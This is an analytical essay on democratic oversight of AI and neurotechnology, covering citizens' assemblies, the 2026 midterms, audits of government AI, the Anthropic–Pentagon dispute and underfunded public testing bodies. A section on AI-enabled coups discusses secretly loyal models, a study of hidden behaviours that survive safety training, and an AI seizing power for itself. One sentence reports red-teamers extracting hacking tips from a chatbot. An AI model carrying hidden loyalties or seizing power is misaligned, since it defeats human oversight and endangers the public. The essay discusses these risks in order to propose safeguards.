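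Snohomish County's assembly came after press reports that local officials were using ChatGPT. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the organisers posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. The members recommended that AI alone should never decide matters affecting residents' rights or benefits. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began the process, whereas KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 members. If both figures are right, more than a quarter dropped out, which could have left the group less balanced than the one chosen by lottery.

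The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the EU panel drew people from all 27 member states, but that AI was only one of its many topics. A German assembly had the narrower task of considering AI in public services and care. *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* describes plans for 80 people to meet on eight days between April and June 2026.

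### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began experimenting with public input in 2023. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and rewrote the popular ones as a constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half.

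They then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two performed about equally well at language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Anthropic later used one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. It replaced its whole list of principles with a new constitution in January 2026. The experiment therefore changed a commercial model only slightly, and Anthropic chose which result to use.

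OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public. OpenAI set up a staff team to continue the work in January 2024, but did not report that any of the ten projects had changed a model. In August 2025, however, it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people to judge possible chatbot answers, compared their views with its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), and changed some of the rules where the two differed. The company again decided which disagreements to act on.

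### Consultations open to everyone

An open consultation can reach far more people than an assembly, but people decide for themselves whether to respond. UNESCO held one for its recommendation on neurotechnology. In 2024 a group of 24 experts wrote a first draft, and UNESCO invited comments from governments, companies, academics and civil society, receiving more than 8,000 contributions. The experts revised the text, and government representatives negotiated it in May 2025 before the member states adopted it.

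The 8,000 contributions to UNESCO's consultation cannot be counted as 8,000 people, because one organisation can comment on many paragraphs, and they are not a sample of world opinion. The process was better suited to finding faults in the draft, because a patient group or a device engineer may notice a problem that 20 randomly chosen people would miss. The public could comment on the draft, but governments made the decisions.

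When Britain's medical device regulator sought views on AI in healthcare, it received responses from 760 people and institutions, and a partner charity ran deliberative sessions with members of the public (MHRA, 2026). The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The organisers say that the survey is not nationally representative, so this figure doesn't show how common this view is worldwide.

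### AI in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026, Americans voted on one part of AI development, where companies may build data centres. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count in which voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures across 10 states. Some measures banned or paused construction, while others were only advisory. Voters also elected candidates who had campaigned against data centres, including Gina Hinojosa as governor of Texas, despite heavy campaign spending by the AI industry.

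*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose one in their community. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

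AI looks much less important in polls where people choose among many issues. Only 1% of voters named AI as the country's biggest problem in a June poll by Echelon Insights (2026), and 4% ranked it first or second. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. The results are compatible, since a voter can care about a data centre and still care more about the cost of living. Asking directly about data centres in an exit poll also reminds people of them.

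Some people oppose data centres for reasons other than distrust of AI. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% of American adults opposed having one nearby. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics, but that doesn't prove the issue changed their votes.

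The elections gave Congress a reason to take AI seriously but little guidance on what to do. Legislators cannot tell from a vote against a data centre whether the voter wants a regulator to approve models before release. Brain implants are even less likely to decide an election while so few people have them, so a citizens' jury may be the better way to learn what an informed public thinks of them.

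### Does participation make a decision legitimate?

Rose, who works at IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that involving the public would help restore the legitimacy that governments and technology companies have lost. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) offers some support, citing a 2023 OECD survey in which people's confidence that they could take part in politics and have a voice was the strongest driver of trust in government. Trust would satisfy Abiri's standard of legitimacy but not Lazar's, which requires authority that comes from democratic procedures. Three features of citizens' juries make it doubtful that they can supply that authority.

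#### Small samples

A jury of 20 people cannot represent a country precisely. Even if Nesta had drawn its jurors at random, a group that makes up 5% of the population would be missing from more than a third of such juries. Thirteen of the 20 jurors put freedom of choice among their top three conditions for trustworthy neurotechnology. With a random sample of that size, the share of the public who would do the same after similar discussions could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Nesta warns against treating the jury's votes as public opinion.

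Defenders can reply that a jury's reasons are more useful than its percentages. The neurodivergent jurors' argument about schools deserves an answer no matter how many people share it. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that press coverage could bring such arguments to people who did not take part. This is a good argument for using juries as advisers, but not for letting them decide for everyone else.

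#### Sponsors who set the question and the briefing

The ICO assumed that neurotechnology would go ahead and asked jurors how to manage it. Jurors also wanted to discuss what a society full of such devices should look like, but this was beyond the regulator's remit. The briefing on wellbeing came from someone whose company sells a wellbeing device, and jurors were most comfortable with wellbeing and safety uses. They may have had good reasons, but because of the jury's design, we can't tell how much the choice of speaker influenced them.

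The Swiss assembly had more freedom, because its members chose their own issues. But the EPFL AI Center organised, hosted and partly paid for it, and a professor from the centre gave the main introduction to AI. The members then proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped build, as examples. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that the organisers behaved fairly, but they could not easily have noticed arguments that nobody presented to them.

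The briefing matters because deliberation changes views. The Swiss participants became more favourable to AI on average. So did people in several countries who took part in a forum for Meta, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. In an experiment by Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues, summarised on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, participants became more willing to let AI assist with decisions after learning about specific uses.

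The last two exercises had control groups, which makes it unlikely that outside news caused the change. But a control group cannot show whether people learned something true or absorbed a slant in the materials. Organisers could test this by having supporters of a technology brief half the participants and critics brief the other half, then bringing the two groups together to see whether they still disagreed. As a simpler precaution, Snohomish County planned to make all its meetings and materials public and have an outside body evaluate the process, according to the Everett Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*.

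#### Advice that binds no one

The OECD lists disconnection from decision-making as a persistent problem with public participation. None of the assemblies on AI could compel anyone to act, so a sponsor could praise the members, adopt the proposals it already liked and ignore the rest.

Making the advice binding would create a different problem, because voters cannot remove 40 randomly chosen people who make a bad decision. A jury can instead prepare a decision for people who do have authority. In Ireland, for example, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the ban in 2018.

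Governments can also make an assembly harder to ignore or dissolve. Mehr Demokratie's *The citizens’ assembly that is here to stay* explains that South Korea wrote a permanent citizens' assembly into its climate law in April 2026, so politicians no longer decide each time whether to convene one. For a single jury, the easiest improvement is a duty to reply to its recommendations. Snohomish's council is expected to say which proposals it will carry out, which it won't, and why. The ICO could do the same when it publishes its neurotechnology guidance, and could ask ministers to respond to the recommendation for a new legal category.

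## Oversight of governments' own use

A government can answer every recommendation from a citizens' jury and still disclose little about its own use of AI. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". Governments have powers that developers lack, such as stopping someone's benefits, imprisoning them or starting a war. They also appoint many of the officials who are supposed to hold them to account.

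### Why secrecy and automation weaken the usual checks

Democracies rely on legislatures, courts, inspectors general (officials who investigate their own agencies) and freedom of information laws to constrain governments. Secrecy and automation cause different problems for each:

| | Effect of secrecy | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Legislatures** | Few members see classified programmes, and they cannot discuss them publicly | Small staffs cannot examine thousands of automated decisions |
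| **Courts** | People often cannot prove that a secret programme affected them | A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision |
| **Inspectors general** | The US defense secretary can halt some investigations on security grounds, but must explain this to Congress | Investigators need technical skill and access to a supplier's model |
| **Freedom of information** | Agencies can withhold classified records | Agencies need only release records they hold, and suppliers may claim trade secrecy |

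Secrecy can end a court case before a judge considers whether a programme is legal. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their own messages.

Automation can weaken accountability even when nothing is classified. The Stimson Center describes a Florida policing programme in which officers visited people whom software had flagged as likely offenders. A former officer said the policy was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". Officers imposed disproportionate fines for things like overgrown grass. A resident could contest the fine in court without challenging the score that had prompted the visit. The programme ended only after a lawsuit in 2024, four years after a newspaper exposed it.

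Checks inside the US executive have also weakened. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of independent regulatory agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo sees the ruling as an attempt to make government easier to understand, so that voters can tell who is responsible. But an official whom the president can dismiss is badly placed to investigate the president's use of AI.

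### What AI laws exempt

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later uses the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. The Act also covers police, border agencies, courts and benefits offices, and classes many of their uses as high-risk, so *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) overstates the exemption when it says that the Act excludes state actors. However, police and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see.

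The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence. It also lets countries exclude activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. California's SB 53 regulates developers, not the agencies that use their models, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The White House rules for the federal inventory do not cover AI in national security systems, so the inventory's count of 3,611 uses leaves out many of those with the highest stakes.

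Governments can reasonably keep some information from the public, because publishing how an army detects missiles, for example, would help its enemies. Legislators can still examine that information in private.

### Notifying legislators within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues want legislators to learn promptly about offensive cyber systems that can start an operation without a person approving it. Their procedure has four steps:

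1. Officials authorise such a system for operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive systems are exempt.
2. Within 72 hours, the government notifies a legislative committee that has access to secrets. The notice describes the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. It also confirms that officials have established who deployed and commands the system, and have weighed civilian harm against military gain.
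3. The committee questions, in private, the staff who carried out this review.
4. The committee publishes a finding without the secret details.

The committee could not veto the operation. Private questioning matters because a government can easily write a reassuring summary, but several officials would struggle to keep a false story consistent. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this. They also point out that if the duty began only once officials had formally established who was responsible, a government could avoid it by never doing so. The law should therefore impose the duty from the moment officials authorise the system.

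Many existing committees could not legally receive such a notice:

| | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | The committee can normally examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| **Australia** | The committee cannot review particular operations, whether past, present or planned |
| **France** | The committee cannot see ongoing operations or the government's instructions about them |
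| **Germany** | The committee oversees the intelligence services but not the military's cyber forces |
| **India** | The defence committee has no right to classified operational briefings |
| **United States** | The intelligence committees receive notice of covert actions, but military cyber operations go to other committees |

Malik and colleagues conclude that only the American intelligence committees could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for covert actions. The obstacles are mostly deliberate, since governments agreed to share secrets with legislators only if the legislators did not second-guess operations under way. Canada offers a compromise in which a minister can block the review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. The proposal would add a duty to notify the committee when an operation starts.

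The paper makes the gap in American oversight look larger than it is. It contrasts the notice Congress gets within 48 hours of operations to kill or capture particular people with the quarterly briefings it gets on military cyber operations. But since 2017 the Pentagon has also had to notify Congress within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation. Congress still gets no notice when officials authorise an autonomous system, before it has done any damage.

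The paper's historical evidence consists of three cyber operations: Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges; NotPetya, Russian malware that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. According to the paper, no legislature reviewed any of them in advance. That is weak evidence for the proposal, because Russia and China would not have adopted it, and a secret briefing to Congress about Stuxnet might have left no public trace.

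The comparison of statutes is more useful, although the researchers checked their reading only against three instances of one language model. All three rated only the American committees as clearly qualifying. But their scores exactly matched the researchers' in only 53% of cases, and copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

### Reviewing decisions that agencies make with AI

Most government AI is far less secret than a cyber weapon. Caputo, a legal scholar, examines what happens when an agency uses a model to write rules or decide claims. Courts usually check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave reasons, because judges cannot redo its technical work. A language model can write plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the decision, so this check could become worthless.

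Under Caputo's proposal, an agency that wanted to use a model to recommend which disability claims to approve, for example, would first compile a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would record the model's role, its data, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, any changes to it, and the official responsible. It would also record whether a person reviews each recommendation and whether reviewers ever disagree with the model, since a reviewer who approves everything within seconds isn't providing human oversight.

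Suppose retraining the model cuts the approval rate from 40% to 34%, although the eligibility rules have not changed. This would probably count as a "material model change", so the agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. If the new model in effect applied a different standard of disability, the agency would have to follow the ordinary procedure for amending a rule, which usually includes public comment.

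If a rejected claimant sued, the court would apply "deference to audit". It would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable if the agency had properly tested and monitored the model and an independent auditor had confirmed this. The claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. The court could order the agency to fix the model without cancelling every decision it had influenced. It could also let the claimant's experts examine a supplier's trade secrets in confidence.

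The presumption could be unfair to individuals. A model could pass its audit and still wrongly reject 2% of a million claims, denying benefits to 20,000 people. Few of them could afford an expert to find the flaw. Caputo proposes using AI to explain each rejection and help people appeal, but this would work only if someone with authority then reconsidered the case.

Caputo suggests combining auditors inside each agency, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central review of high-impact systems, possibly in the White House budget office. Of these, the Government Accountability Office is the best placed to check the executive because it works for Congress.

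Caputo supports the proposal with legal history and doctrine, not a trial. The proposal depends on audit costs rising more slowly than the systems' complexity, which is possible because one audit can cover many decisions. Caputo accepts that otherwise the dossier will be just another layer of paperwork. An agency could test this with one benefits system before Congress requires dossiers everywhere.

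### Replacing the people whom rulers need

Courts and legislatures also depend on soldiers and officials who refuse unlawful orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard. Their argument has three main premises:

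1. Seizing and keeping power has required the cooperation of many people, who could refuse.
2. AI may become able to do much of their work, including planning, hacking, administration and controlling weapons.
3. A few people may be able to direct the most capable AI without effective checks.

The third premise could come true in several ways. A head of state might order the military to deploy AI that obeys him personally. A company's leaders might have exclusive use of a model much better at strategy and hacking than anyone else's. They might also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, then use it to help build later models that the army buys. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models hidden harmful behaviours that standard safety training did not remove. This suggests that a hidden loyalty could be hard to remove, but it does not suggest that anyone has built a secretly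 loyal model capable of running a coup.

The proposed safeguards aim to restore the need for cooperation. Developers would train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and prevent any one employee from secretly altering them. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid putting large automated forces under one person's command. Legislatures, courts and other bodies would also have access to powerful models, so the executive would not have a monopoly on them.

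The second premise is the most doubtful in the near term, since software cannot occupy a parliament building without robots or people. A plotter would also have to trust the AI. One commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter who replaced people with AI would have few people left to control the AI, which could make it easier for the AI to seize power for itself.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. If more institutions have access to powerful models, thieves have more places to steal them from. A model that refuses illegal orders may not help against a leader who first changes the law, and whoever decides what the model counts as a coup has a great deal of power. Still, tests for hidden loyalties would be worth having even if a coup is unlikely. The argument about coups does not require a device that reads minds, unlike the argument that brain implants could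 entrench dictators.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company may refuse an elected government. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two bans, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

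On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The department then formally designated the company a risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results:

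| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal definition of the risk** | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system |
| **Decision** | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |
| **Main reasons** | The government unlawfully retaliated against criticism and gave no hearing beforehand | Training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive |
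| **What it covers** | The broader restrictions on agencies and contractors | Claude in the department's own systems and its contractors' work for it |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the difference in definitions was central to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority did not have to find that Anthropic meant any harm. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

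The courts also weighed the facts differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, access it once it was in a national security system, or enforce the two restrictions technically. In that case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The Washington majority thought it was enough that Anthropic could train restrictions into the model, and cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. In one instance that Lin discussed, the user was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had the ordinary commercial version.

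According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. She did not think it covered an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

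#### Should a company be able to refuse?

The government's best argument rests on the same principle as the case for regulating AI companies, that elected officials should decide public policy. Voters elected the president and Congress, not Amodei. If a supplier can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out with its product, it has a private veto over public policy. Commanders also need to know in advance that a system will work. MeriTalk reports that the department and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

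Anthropic's best argument is that declining to sell something is different from governing. Nobody in the California case disputed that the department could choose another supplier. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says the exceptions concern only broad areas of use. Winning an election also does not entitle a government to punish its critics. And a promise to obey the law is a weak limit where the law is out of date. For example, US agencies need a warrant to demand location data from a phone company but can buy it from brokers, and AI could turn such data into profiles of millions of people.

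A company should be able to refuse if it states its limits before signing and doesn't secretly change the product afterwards. The government should be free to buy elsewhere, and Congress could pass a law requiring the company to supply its product, which courts could review. By this standard, the Pentagon could reasonably remove Claude from its own systems, but it went well beyond choosing a supplier when it banned contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

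However, a company's refusal gives the public little lasting protection. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defense secretary can rewrite it. People who want firm limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance need Congress to enact them, since neither Anthropic nor Hegseth answers directly to voters.

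### Military, police and court uses of neurotechnology

States have used brain technology much less than AI, and most of the documented military work is research. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported a test of a system that looked for threats in camera images. The software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. This fell to five when a person wearing an EEG cap viewed the images and the system used their brain responses to filter them. In 2019 DARPA funded six teams to develop interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery, for example to control drones. US Navy special forces have also tried a commercial headset that sends weak currents into the brain.

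Claims about other countries' programmes are harder to check. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing "purported brain-control weaponry", but did not publish evidence of a working weapon. In 2022 a state-backed institute in Hefei said it had used brain waves and facial expressions to measure Communist Party members' response to political education, then deleted the post after public criticism. The claim is evidence of official interest in such a tool, but does not establish that the tool worked.

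Police have used EEG to look for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime. Dubai's police said in 2021 that such a test had helped them identify a murderer. India's Supreme Court has banned compulsory tests, but forensic laboratories can test people who consent. Someone in custody may find it hard to refuse, especially if the police treat refusal as a sign of guilt. The test can also mislead, because an innocent person who witnessed the crime or read about it in a newspaper may recognise the same details.

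American courts have been cautious about using brain tests to detect lies or hidden knowledge. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a brain-scan lie test that a psychologist accused of fraud had offered in his defence. An Iowa court did consider an EEG recognition test from Terry Harrington, who was serving a life sentence for murder. The state's Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 2003 because prosecutors had withheld police reports, not because of the test. Defendants more often use brain scans to argue for a lighter sentence, which does not involve the state looking for hidden thoughts.

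Compulsory monitoring of offenders remains a proposal. A 2022 report for the Law Society of England and Wales discussed whether courts might one day use neurotechnology to monitor offenders as an alternative to prison. An offender might prefer this, but consent given under threat of imprisonment is weak. Soldiers face similar pressure if refusing a device could damage their careers.

If police can get recordings from an existing device, they may not need a new one. Ohio police used a warrant to get data from a man's pacemaker, and prosecutors charged him with arson in 2017 partly because his heart rhythms did not seem to fit his account of escaping the fire. A speech implant's log could reveal much more. The US Supreme Court has long allowed police to take a suspect's blood because it treats blood as physical evidence, not testimony, but it has not decided which category brain recordings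 belong to. The EU's AI Act classifies AI lie detectors for police as high-risk but does not ban them. Before many people have implants, legislatures could forbid police to search recordings for inner speech, even with a warrant.

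## Expertise, industry influence and jurisdiction as obstacles

A legislature that wants to protect brain recordings or inspect frontier models has to understand these technologies early enough to change them. It also has to resist influence from companies that know more about them than it does, and its laws may not apply where those companies operate.

### Rules that come too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University argued that a government can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, carmakers had designed engines to run on leaded petrol long before most governments accepted that the lead was harming people.

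Brain implants are still at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma. Legislators could impose almost any rule on them without disrupting many lives, but nobody knows what a decoder will be able to read in ten years. Frontier AI is in a worse position because it has become hard to change before anyone understands it well.

Governments that act early can overreach, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, cites early attempts to regulate cyber activities as examples. But if they wait, courts often end up using existing laws to oversee a technology that has no clear rules, argues *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53. The report cites the prosecution of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet in 1988. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI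 is a recent example.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He wanted to rely less on predicting harm and to make mistakes easier to correct. A government should watch for signs of error and prefer options it can reverse. For frontier models, this favours hosted chatbots over published weights, which nobody can recall. For neurodata, it favours limits on pooling recordings before companies train models on them.

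Reversibility can conflict with performance, though. A surgeon can usually remove electrodes that rest outside the brain more safely than ones that penetrate it, but penetrating electrodes pick up more detail, which someone like T15 may need in order to speak.

The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers took a similar position in their joint statement of 16 November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They would let lower-risk uses of AI progress quickly but require stronger testing and safeguards for highly autonomous systems and deployments that are hard to reverse. They also say Europe must expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop it.

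### What public experts have to work with

The government bodies that test or supervise frontier models are small. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the US testing centre, CAISI, has about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan. The UK's AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year. The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office started with €46.5 million, according to a 2025 figure in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

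| | Budget | Staff | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI (United States)** | About $15 million in 2026 | Less than a third of the UK institute's | None |
| **AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)** | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| **AI Office (European Union)** | €46.5 million at the start | More than 40 on AI safety | Can demand documents, test models and seek fines |

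Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in 11 hours and the UK institute's in less than three days.

This comparison exaggerates the problem. Developers spend heavily on the computing power to train and run models, but an inspector doesn't have to build what it inspects, just as the FDA reviews brain implants without making them.

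A better measure is the cost of the work the government has assigned to CAISI. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The administration has requested $28 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from the agency that houses CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte told a hearing in July that the centre would need close to $100 million (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*), although his own bill provides $20 million.

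Governments also struggle to compete on pay. The UK institute caps salaries below its senior leadership at £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The EU's fixed pay scales have slowed its hiring. The Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, says that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150 people.

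#### Knowledge without power, and power without knowledge

The UK institute's well-funded team has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. It published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. But The New York Times points out that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how companies train their best models.

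The EU, by contrast, has legal powers over developers, but staff and budget constraints have hampered enforcement, according to reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A small unit also has to choose which risks to focus on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its effort on cyberattacks and loss of control just because they make headlines.

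The US government has acted forcefully without relying much on its own experts. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but that the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd's office raised the matter in a letter to two White House officials that month (2026).

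By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear politics will influence its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

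More money alone would not solve this. Congress could write the centre's duties into law, including a duty to publish, so that an administration could not order it to stay silent. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would probably struggle to protect the centre's director from dismissal.

The money could come from developers, as some of the FDA's funding does. A compulsory levy of 0.7% of Anthropic's operating expenses last year would have raised the whole $84 million. IFP instead suggests supplementing public funding with a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support the centre's work. Voluntary gifts are riskier than a levy because a donor can stop giving after an unwelcome finding. The same concern applies to the model credits, worth up to £200 million, that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a British biosecurity programme.

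### Influence and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. In a 2013 book on the subject, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss add that the regulator must favour the industry consistently and that the industry's own efforts must be the cause. One lenient decision is therefore not capture. An agency may be captured if it would allow a model's release whatever its tests found, but it is doing its job if it allows the release because the tests found the model safe.

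Companies can also capture a regulator by getting strict rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Anthropic's support for tougher AI laws may be sincere, but legislators should still check whether a rule the company favours would burden its rivals more than Anthropic.

Experience in the industry is not evidence of capture either. Several leaders of the UK institute used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the institute, although keeping it could have made him far richer. The institute has continued to find faults in these companies' models, which a captured body would be unlikely to do.

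Excluding people who have worked at AI companies deprives the government of technical expertise. The White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began to lead CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. Trump's first two senior AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from venture capital, so they knew more about investing in technology than about testing models.

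#### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. AI interests now spend much more than that on elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Two networks dominate political spending on AI. Leading the Future has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker* reports that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm opposes state AI rules and wants federal law to override them. Public First Action supports candidates who want more government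 oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are independent of the groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

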